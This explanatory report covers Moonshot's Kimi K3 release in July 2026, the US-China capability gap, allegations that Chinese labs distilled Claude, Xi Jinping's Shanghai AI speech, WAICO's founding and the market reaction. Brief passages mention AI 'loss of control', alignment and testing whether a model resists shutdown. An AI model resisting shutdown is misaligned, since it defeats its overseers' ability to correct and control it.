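Moonshot ran every benchmark at K3's highest effort level, the only one available at launch, and mostly ran rival models at their highest levels too. But K3 needs an unusual amount of time and text to reach its best scores. Artificial Analysis reported on 21 July that K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task on AA-Briefcase, nearly three times as many as K2.6, and took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. The extra tokens also cancel most of K3's price advantage. Across the whole Intelligence Index, K3 cost $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04.

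K3 scores much lower without long reasoning. After Moonshot added a low-effort mode, Artificial Analysis' later pages listed K3 at 44 points at maximum effort and 17 at low effort. The pages do not give the index version, but a change of version could hardly explain such a large gap.

Many popular tests are also too easy to separate the best models, a problem known as saturation. On GPQA-Diamond, all six models in Moonshot's table scored between 91.0 and 94.1. A week before K3's launch, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported a clear example in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond and on two of three sets of competition mathematics problems. But on PortBench, an unpublished test that no laboratory could have trained on, in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8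 scored 60.7%.

Developers also choose which results to publish. When CAISI examined DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, in the spring of 2026, V4 appeared roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report but fell behind on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance. Moonshot's table may overstate K3's performance in the same way, although it is long and includes many tests that K3 lost. The Artificial Analysis index is the strongest check because Moonshot did not choose its contents, and K3 still came third.

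### The gap in months

The size of the capability gap depends partly on how one measures it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, describes three methods. Counting from the best American model that the Chinese one has overtaken makes the gap look too long, while counting from the next American model above it makes the gap look too short. The third method is to draw a smooth line through each country's results over time and measure the distance between the lines. Scaling01 prefers this method but admits that it hides sudden jumps and so could be unfair to K3.

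The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of test. Artificial Analysis found K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, so by that measure the gap was about three months. The unofficial Epoch result implied a gap of six months.

Mowshowitz argues that the gap had to be more than three months, because K3 was clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. He estimates at least four months, with six as his median guess, but says the error bars are wide because few people had yet managed to use the model. Servers were so busy in the first days that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers.

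Mowshowitz also thinks Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, tried to measure pretraining alone. He used mathematics problems that a model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, because post-training helps less with these. K3 scored about halfway between Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That would put the gap at almost eleven months, but Greenblatt estimated it at about eight after allowing for K3's other strengths.

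Government testers had measured earlier Chinese models more systematically. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It later found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier, in December 2025.

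*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, covers only hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to the level of an expert with ten years' experience, and matched each open-weight model to the closed models with similar success rates. GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

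AISI warned that this might not last. Its comparison included closed models only up to February 2026, and two months later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from before that jump. K3's ExploitBench score suggests that it had not made the jump either, since it was below the 41% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5 and far below the 57% for Mythos Preview.

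The difference between short and long tasks also matters for K3. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) connects it to a common industry view that open-weight models can look very strong but generalise less well to unfamiliar work. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the British measurements lend some support to this view.

American leaders had expected China to take longer to get this close. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the overall American lead at six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for at least another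 six months, while Elon Musk had suggested early 2027.

K3 arrived at the short end of those forecasts, but the American models still led. The best overall estimate is that K3 was about six months behind in July 2026. The gap was smaller in everyday programming, where K3 was nearly level, and larger in the abilities that depend most on pretraining. Because models now improve faster, a six-month gap is also a bigger difference in capability than it used to be.

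### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

One explanation for K3's strength is that Moonshot trained it partly on the answers of American models, a practice known as distillation. If so, its scores might overstate its general ability, because a model can learn to imitate a stronger one on the kinds of task its makers collected and still do worse on others. A White House memorandum of 23 April made this argument about Chinese models in general, saying that distilled models appear comparable "on select benchmarks" but don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and pointed to the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

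The most specific accusation is still the one Anthropic made in February, when it alleged that Moonshot and two other laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). The figures make it likely that Moonshot distilled Claude at some point, but they do not show how much this contributed to K3, because they cover three companies together and concern earlier models.

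Mowshowitz is sure that distillation from Claude contributed to K3, and equally sure that it was nowhere near the whole explanation. He suspects that most of the distillation was from Fable 5. The dates make that difficult, though not impossible, because Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks before K3's launch (a few days in June before the export ban, and then from 1 July). Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stages of post-training, but hardly for much else. Older Claude models had been available for far longer.

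The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Claude refuses most requests for help with attacks, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would be trained on few examples of hacking and many of ordinary programming. There are also simpler explanations. Moonshot may have put little hacking into K3's training data, as some people believe Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. Or K3 may just be worse at the long chains of difficult reasoning that attacks on a browser require.

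Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain K3's performance. After programming with K3, he judged it about equal to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a gap of roughly four to six months. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so Ball had no commercial reason to overrate K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance only by learning from American ones.

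In Moonshot's own results, K3 outscored Fable 5 on eight of the 20 coding and agent tests, which would be surprising if it were merely a copy. Moonshot also could not have gained the ability to train a model of that size from Claude's answers.

Chinese critics see the American charges as political. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the charges extend an old story about the theft of American intellectual property and prepare for sanctions on models and algorithms as well as chips. That may fairly describe what the American government wants, but it does not settle whether the copying took place.

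More evidence came out in November. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Three days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a report, finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. That finding is imprecise, and the committee was arguing for new restrictions.

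The most telling evidence that distillation helped Chinese laboratories comes from Z.ai, whose next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation during 2026. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on those defences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. If the defences did slow Z.ai, distillation must have been speeding up its work. Moonshot may depend on distillation less.

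### The gap in December 2026

Moonshot had a successor to K3 by late October. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (Park, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, fourth in the world and three points behind the leader. In April, K2.6 had also ranked fourth, three points behind. Moonshot seems to have stayed in about the same place over those six months, though the comparison is rough because the versions of the index differ.

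K3.1 Pro is newer than K3 but scored 55, below K3's July score of 57, because the index had changed again. Artificial Analysis' later pages list K3.1 Pro at 46 and K3 at 44, which suggests a small improvement.

Other Chinese laboratories later did better where K3 had been weak, or got strong results from much smaller models. In October DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis' index of hacking and security tasks, completing 57% of them. In August Willison noted with astonishment that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored one point below GLM-5.2 on the main index with 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as K3.

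The leading American models also improved. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 of the index on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis. By 20 November Google had also released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis saw as a sign that the company's releases were speeding up. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says the 750-billion-parameter model performs like one three or four times its size. That would put it in K3's class four months after K3's release.

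About six months is still a reasonable estimate of the gap in December 2026, but the evidence is thinner than it was for July, and the gap is now more likely to grow than to shrink. A headline on 27 November, in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of up to nine months. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which will have about 3 trillion parameters, may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with its plans told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if new American rules cut off its access to computing power abroad. If a Chinese laboratory releases a model six months behind the frontier and then nothing for a year, it will be 18 months behind by the end of that year, unless the Americans slow down too.

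## Xi's speech and the founding of WAICO, 17 July 2026

Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai a day after K3 went on sale. He talked about what governments should do, and aimed much of the speech at countries without a leading AI laboratory of their own. He did not mention K3, Moonshot or any other AI company.

Xi had never attended the conference before. Sheehan calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came at study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, makes this point in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialist comments. This time the government published a full English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026).

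The audience included official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also spoke. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that all four endorsed Xi's proposals, but it merges their speeches into a single paragraph of praise, which makes it poor evidence of what any one of them said.

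### The four observations

Xi began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop in New Hampshire, where the field of artificial intelligence got its name. Sheehan was surprised that Xi credited the United States so early in the speech, and doubts Xi would have done so if relations between the two countries had been more openly hostile. Xi then asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", how to keep decisions secure when algorithms take part in them, how to handle the ethical problems, and how to bring AI to everyone while the gap between rich and poor countries widens. He answered with four "observations", on openness, security, culture and global governance.

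Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and to use AI to modernise old industries and build new ones. This was his only mention of open source. Chinese officials also use "openness" for trade and investment, so the word is not necessarily a further reference to open technology.

Many foreign specialists listened for a sign of whether Beijing would keep letting companies publish their best models. Sheehan heard no change, because the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had a very similar single line encouraging open-source AI. He had expected a stronger endorsement if the government was fully committed. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, gives the line more weight because people had begun to doubt that the policy could last. Training costs are rising, which tempts companies to keep their models closed and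 charge for them, and stronger models are more dangerous to release. Schaefer concludes that Xi is not ready to give up open source, because it offers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That may well be his motive, but he was recommending a policy to all countries and made no promise about what Chinese companies could publish.

His second observation was that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official translators switch between the two without much logic. Sheehan also warns people who work on AI safety not to read too much into "emergency response". China's first technical document on emergencies involving generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks", and to a lesser extent with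 data security, cyberattacks and tampering with models.

In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but Sheehan reads this as veiled criticism of the United States. Washington had cited national security to justify its limits on chip sales and its June order to Anthropic. Xi did not explain how to tell a legitimate security measure from an overstretched one. He had just asked governments to control AI more tightly for security, so a country accused of overstretching could cite that request in its defense.

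The third observation was that AI should not wear away the differences between civilisations and cultures. Sheehan writes that policymakers in Washington tend to ignore this kind of language, while people in many countries, especially small and developing ones, see the danger as real. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that China would respect the principle when it was inconvenient. Taiwan is building a language model from government data, ethnic minority languages and the traditional Chinese characters that the mainland has replaced, so that it can depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

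In his last observation, Xi made his main diplomatic request. He asked countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations, to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He did not set a date, name a forum or say what the framework would contain. If it needs everyone's agreement, the United States can delay it, and in Paris in 2025 the United States refused to sign even a call for closer coordination.

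Xi also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". Sheehan hears in the phrase a reference to China's official history, which holds that foreign powers were able to humiliate the country in the nineteenth century largely because it had missed the industrial revolution. The phrase puts China on the same side as countries that fear missing the AI revolution, although China is now one of the two leading AI powers.

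### "Controllable" and "loss of control"

Officials and companies will quote Xi's words for years, in disputes over regulation and in applications for grants, so it matters that some of them have several meanings. "Controllable" is one of the oldest terms in Chinese AI policy. Sheehan traces how its use has widened:

- In the 2010s it referred vaguely to the state's control over the technology that AI depends on.
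- From the early 2020s, some documents used it for humanity's control over AI.
- More recently it has also covered control of industrial systems that run on AI.

In DigiChina, Arcesati adds political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. A ministry could therefore cite the same sentence from Xi to justify censoring a chatbot, buying Chinese chips or testing whether a model resists shutdown.

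The longer phrase about keeping AI always under human control is less ambiguous but not new. Sheehan believes it first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms by a science ministry expert committee that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired. Two years later it appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Xi also asked countries to take seriously "inherent and secondary risks", a newer expression that became prominent with a Chinese safety framework of 2025. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flaws in a model or poor training data. Secondary risks are the real-world consequences of people misusing AI, which could be catastrophic according to the framework.

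Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group finds it significant that Xi gave these risks such a prominent place. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it briefly in a list, she writes in DigiChina. Xi had also spent more time on it at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials saw little need to worry about the models themselves and thought it enough to regulate their applications. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she argues, a government that wants to lead has to address dangers that worry people elsewhere. She leaves open whether the change is sincere and whether action will follow. At the time of the speech, China still required little of the companies that make the underlying models.

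Xi used his strongest language near the end of the speech. He quoted an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes; a man of knowledge acts by circumstances." He then said that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan had an AI model, Claude, translate the sentence more literally. In that version, Xi linked the two ideas, saying that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control.

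"Loss of control" is ambiguous too, since Chinese officials have also used it for factory systems that go wrong. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems misbehaving. She counts this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, because a similar warning at a Politburo session in January concerned future technologies in general. He may have used the phrase earlier in speeches that the Party never published in full.

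Arcesati is also unsure that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intended. She sees Xi's phrase "inherent risks" as one hint that they might. But an essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, suggests a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. She writes in DigiChina that Western debates give more attention to the danger of a superintelligent system destroying humanity.

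Sheehan thinks the old saying also suggests that Xi's line on open source describes the current plan, which could change if the technology does, though he admits he may be over-reading it. This is one reason he does not treat the line as a lasting commitment. Schaefer expects China to test models more before release and to set stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xi's text is compatible with both forecasts. It gives Chinese officials grounds to keep models open for now and to restrict them later.

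### What China promised

Xi made three specific promises, all for the next five years.

The first was 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminar programmes, or 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, so each would get about seven places a year on average. The English text has "5,000 opportunities", which could mean 5,000 separate courses, but Sheehan thinks the Chinese word refers to individual trainees. The programme would be very modest if it consisted of seats at short seminars. It would be large if it funded 5,000 doctorates, but Sheehan does not read the promise that way.

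China will also develop centres for cooperation on applying AI with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a security and economic group of China, Russia and several of their Asian neighbours) and BRICS (named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Some countries belong to more than one group, such as Egypt, which is in the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS. Xi did not say where the centres would be, when they would open or what they would offer that countries could not already get directly from China.

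The third promise is that China will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. This promise is the easiest to check. It extends an existing project, since China had presented MAZU at an earlier World AI Conference. It could also do the most immediate good, because storm warnings can save lives even in a country with no AI industry.

Xi valued the core of China's "smart economy" at at least 1 trillion yuan, but gave no monetary figure for any of the promises. He also did not offer chips or computing power, which a poor country would need to run a model like K3 itself.

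### Two companion documents

Two Chinese government bodies also published documents around the time of the conference. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, published an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan.

Agents were the theme of this year's conference. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America who attended, writes in DigiChina that speakers asked whether an agent should have legal status and be liable for the damage it does. They also asked whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal so that the authorities can monitor them, and which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries deal with each other. Countries cannot settle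 that last question separately, so whoever drafts the standards early may have a lasting influence.

According to Costigan, the Cyberspace Administration's initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". This resembles the principle China promoted for the internet at Wuzhen. The regulator also has an institutional interest in the subject. It runs the Wuzhen conference, while Shanghai's city government and the foreign ministry run the AI conference. Sheehan sees some competition between them.

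The planning ministry's document includes a line on "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". Costigan thinks China is openly looking for friends outside the West, and that its offer probably matters more to countries with no frontier laboratory, which are the majority. China presents itself as a fellow developing country, but she notes that this is harder to believe as its economic power grows.

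### Who joined WAICO

WAICO, the cooperation body that China had proposed in 2025, was the most concrete result of the week. Its founders signed the Agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech, with Guterres present. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers and that Russia sent the deputy head of its president's office.

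Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO that day. Dominica followed on 30 July and seven more countries on 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, gives the full list and counts Russia as part of Asia.

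| Region | Founders on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
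| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the European Union or the G7, the group of large rich democracies, signed. Several other countries that China might have hoped for also did not sign, including India, which belongs to BRICS, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have both invested heavily in AI. Thailand did not sign in July, although its prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony.

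According to SESEC, a Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. China alone accounts for a large part of that population, and most of the other countries have limited technical abilities. Schaefer sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She finds China's offer more attractive than its earlier attempts at such organisations, but won't be convinced until a broader range of countries signs.

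Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, is worried that Serbia signed. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that a European state has lent early legitimacy to a body meant to make China's state-centred approach seem normal. He thinks Europe should watch which countries follow.

### What WAICO can do

WAICO is based in Shanghai and deals only with civilian AI. It has two organs: a Council of all the members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and a member may leave with a year's notice. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the Agreement article by article.

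WAICO's listed functions are all forms of cooperation. It is to match countries that need AI with others that can supply it, help members build their own abilities, and encourage joint research and open-source development. It is also to "align and coordinate" development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, all three of which Xi asked countries to coordinate in his speech.

None of these functions gives WAICO the power to make rules that bind its members. Magliveras discusses binding principles and guidelines only as something the organisation might produce one day. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation and says membership will not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room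 for limits that members consider necessary, but the reassurance would make little sense if China had designed WAICO as a regulator.

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and if all 20 voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) A minority of the members could therefore adopt a common standard, though none of the listed functions would oblige the rest to apply it.

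The Agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. If only three did, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide a matter. This could happen only if the other country present abstained, because one vote out of two is not a two-thirds majority. He worries more that an organisation with so few members would have little point.

On 17 July WAICO existed only as a signed text, though Xi told his audience it had "come into being". China ratified the Agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It was the first country to do so, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

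Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The scale sorts countries into classes, with a special class for the poorest. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and, with the Council's approval, accept funding from other governments, companies and individuals. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the organisation that promotes the use of its models, although the Agreement forbids gifts that would distort WAICO's purposes.

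WAICO is independent of the United Nations, but the Agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI. Sheehan notes that China took great care to present WAICO as supporting the UN, not replacing it. The UN has an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras writes that neither can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He argues that if WAICO did agree on firm rules, the UN could hardly ignore them.

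Caster describes a slower way for China to gain influence. An organisation that trains officials, coordinates research and helps to set standards can gradually change what governments regard as normal practice, and its members can then argue for that practice in more powerful forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, writes for the institute that on the evidence so far, WAICO mostly seems to bring together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may be a mistake to treat it mainly as a maker of norms. She expects it to win China partners, support at the UN and openings for Chinese AI, with norms spreading through the equipment and models that members install.

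Even without any power to bind, WAICO could probably have the most influence through technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement by a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising them first among WAICO's main functions. Standards are usually voluntary, but switching is expensive for a ministry that has bought software, trained its staff and connected its databases to suit one set.

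## Whether it was a second "DeepSeek moment"

Xi's speech and the founding of WAICO drew less attention abroad than K3 did. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a commentary of 24 July from the London think tank, compares K3 with the DeepSeek release that had wiped billions off American technology shares, and notes that prices had fallen again. (It misdates the earlier fall to the end of 2024.)

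Others used the label differently. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) used it for a fall in share prices. A young woman staffing Moonshot's conference booth used it as a boast, telling Samm Sacks, "This is the next DeepSeek moment!", according to Sacks's account for DigiChina. OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* summarises an opinion piece that used the phrase for the public reaction and argued that the alarm was unwarranted.

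The label was also familiar by then. The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) reports that commentators had applied it to an earlier Moonshot model, K2 Thinking, but markets "barely batted an eye", according to an article on Magzter. Mowshowitz counts ten occasions between R1 and K3 that might have become a DeepSeek moment. So it helps to ask separately whether K3 shocked the markets, surprised people who follow the technology, and influenced politicians.

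### The first headlines

The earliest coverage was fairly careful. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that K3 had been available for only hours, and that benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability. A day later, Axios ran a headline that China had "just erased" America's lead, but the article argued more modestly that K3 didn't have to be the best model to do damage. A model near the frontier that cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 would put pressure on American prices, the valuations of American laboratories and the case for ever larger data centres. By 18 July, Axios had softened its wording to "all but erased".

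In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026), Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year" and marked a moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. His remarks add little evidence beyond the Axios headline, because both relied on Arena's rankings. In the same story, the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025.

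Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* reports that some analysts thought the capability gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". Later testing suggested a gap of months. Morgan Stanley called K3 an "all-round catch-up" in scale, performance and pricing, according to The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026).

### Share prices

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.5% on Thursday 16 July and 1.4% on Friday 17 July. Its combined loss of 2.9% was slightly smaller than the 3.1% it lost on the Monday of the DeepSeek crash.

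K3 probably had little to do with Thursday's fall. Neither Reuters' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026) nor Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) mentioned the model in its account of the day. Both attributed the fall to chip stocks, whose main index fell 4.3%. Shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, had already dropped more than 10% overnight.

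Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed down 4.4% that Thursday, which Mowshowitz listed among the signs that a second panic might be starting. But according to Babu, writing for Reuters, the shares slipped nearly 3% after Bloomberg reported during the day that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late.

Friday's losses are easier to connect with K3. Choe (2026) wrote in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* that news of the model "further shook markets" where investors had worried for weeks about the price of chip shares. Gordon also thought K3 had worsened an existing sell-off, as did Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Share indexes fell 6.5% in Taipei, 4% in Tokyo and 3% in Shanghai. The table lists some of the day's larger falls.

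| Company | Business | Fall on 17 July | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Chinese AI laboratory | Almost 30% | Competition from K3 |
| Cadence | Chip-design software | 9.5% | K3's chip-design demonstration |
| SoftBank | Investment; often seen as a proxy for OpenAI | 9.0% | General AI sell-off, worsened by K3 |
| Synopsys | Chip-design software | 7.9% | K3's chip-design demonstration |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 7.3% | Older doubts about chip demand, worsened by K3 |
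| Netflix | Video streaming | 7.3% | Disappointing results |

The clearest cases are Cadence and Synopsys, whose shares fell after Bloomberg reported that K3 had used free tools for its 48-hour chip design instead of the kind of software they sell, according to Friday's *Stock Market Update*. Investors were quick to react to a chip that existed only in simulation. Z.ai's shares fell the most. Investors seem to have feared that it would lose customers to another Chinese company, which fits badly with a story about China overtaking America.

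Nvidia fell much less than in January 2025, when it lost almost 17% in a day. This time it lost a little over 2% on Thursday, and on Friday it was down 2.8% in the morning and 1.2% by two in the afternoon. The decline was still enough for Apple to briefly overtake it on Friday as the world's most valuable company. Oil prices also rose about 3% that day because of the war between the United States and Iran, which hurt shares in general.

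Chip shares had been volatile all year. By late July, their index had moved by 5% or more on 17 days in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It moved by less than 5% on each of the two days after K3's launch.

Prices recovered, but not immediately. AI shares rose on 20 and 21 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI stocks lead Wall Street higher* (2026), then fell again. The Nasdaq slipped only 0.2% on 27 July, when Moonshot released the weights, but that day's *Stock Market Update* put it about 5% below its pre-K3 level. The index passed that level on 4 August, after strong company results, and the broader S&P 500 set a record the same day (CommBank's *Wall Street closes at record highs on AI earnings*). By then Alphabet had also made up its losses. Nvidia's own results lifted its shares 8.7% on 27 August, according to CommBank's *Tech stocks lift Wall Street as AI growth story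 strengthens* (2026).

K3 hurt a few companies badly for a short time and added to a decline that had other causes. As a market event, it was far smaller than the January 2025 crash.

### Why the 2025 shock was so large

Mowshowitz thinks R1 was an impressive but not very surprising model that a series of coincidences turned into a worldwide shock. Most of those coincidences were missing in July 2026.

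Mowshowitz starts with the "six million dollar model", DeepSeek's figure for training one model. People compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which he likens to saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food. In their launch reports on K3, Axios, Fortune and Newsday gave the price to customers but no training cost. K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. At the prices Fortune quotes, its output tokens cost more than three times as much as GLM-5.2's and 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4's. For an average task, it was barely cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. Goldman Sachs saw this as progress for Chinese laboratories, which had moved from saving money to being able to charge for near-frontier performance.

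K3's size also made it a poor reason to sell chip shares. The analyst Max Weinbach told Ji and Pedone that to run it well, a company needs Nvidia systems that cost $4 million to $6 million each. Sunil Tirumalai, a strategist at the bank UBS, argues more generally in The Korea Times that better models can reduce the computing each task needs and still raise total demand, if the number of tasks grows enough. He gives the example of mobile networks, where each generation made data cheaper to send and total traffic soared. Technology companies similarly increased their spending on data centres after R1.

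The technology investor Gavin Baker expects competition from open-weight models to reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic and leave more money for chipmakers. Neither company was publicly traded in July, so stock prices could not directly show any such loss. Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data was more worried about the market as a whole, and told Ji and Pedone that a second shock could do more harm than the first because companies had built much more since 2025. The August recovery suggests that K3 was not that shock, but the amount of money at risk has continued to grow.

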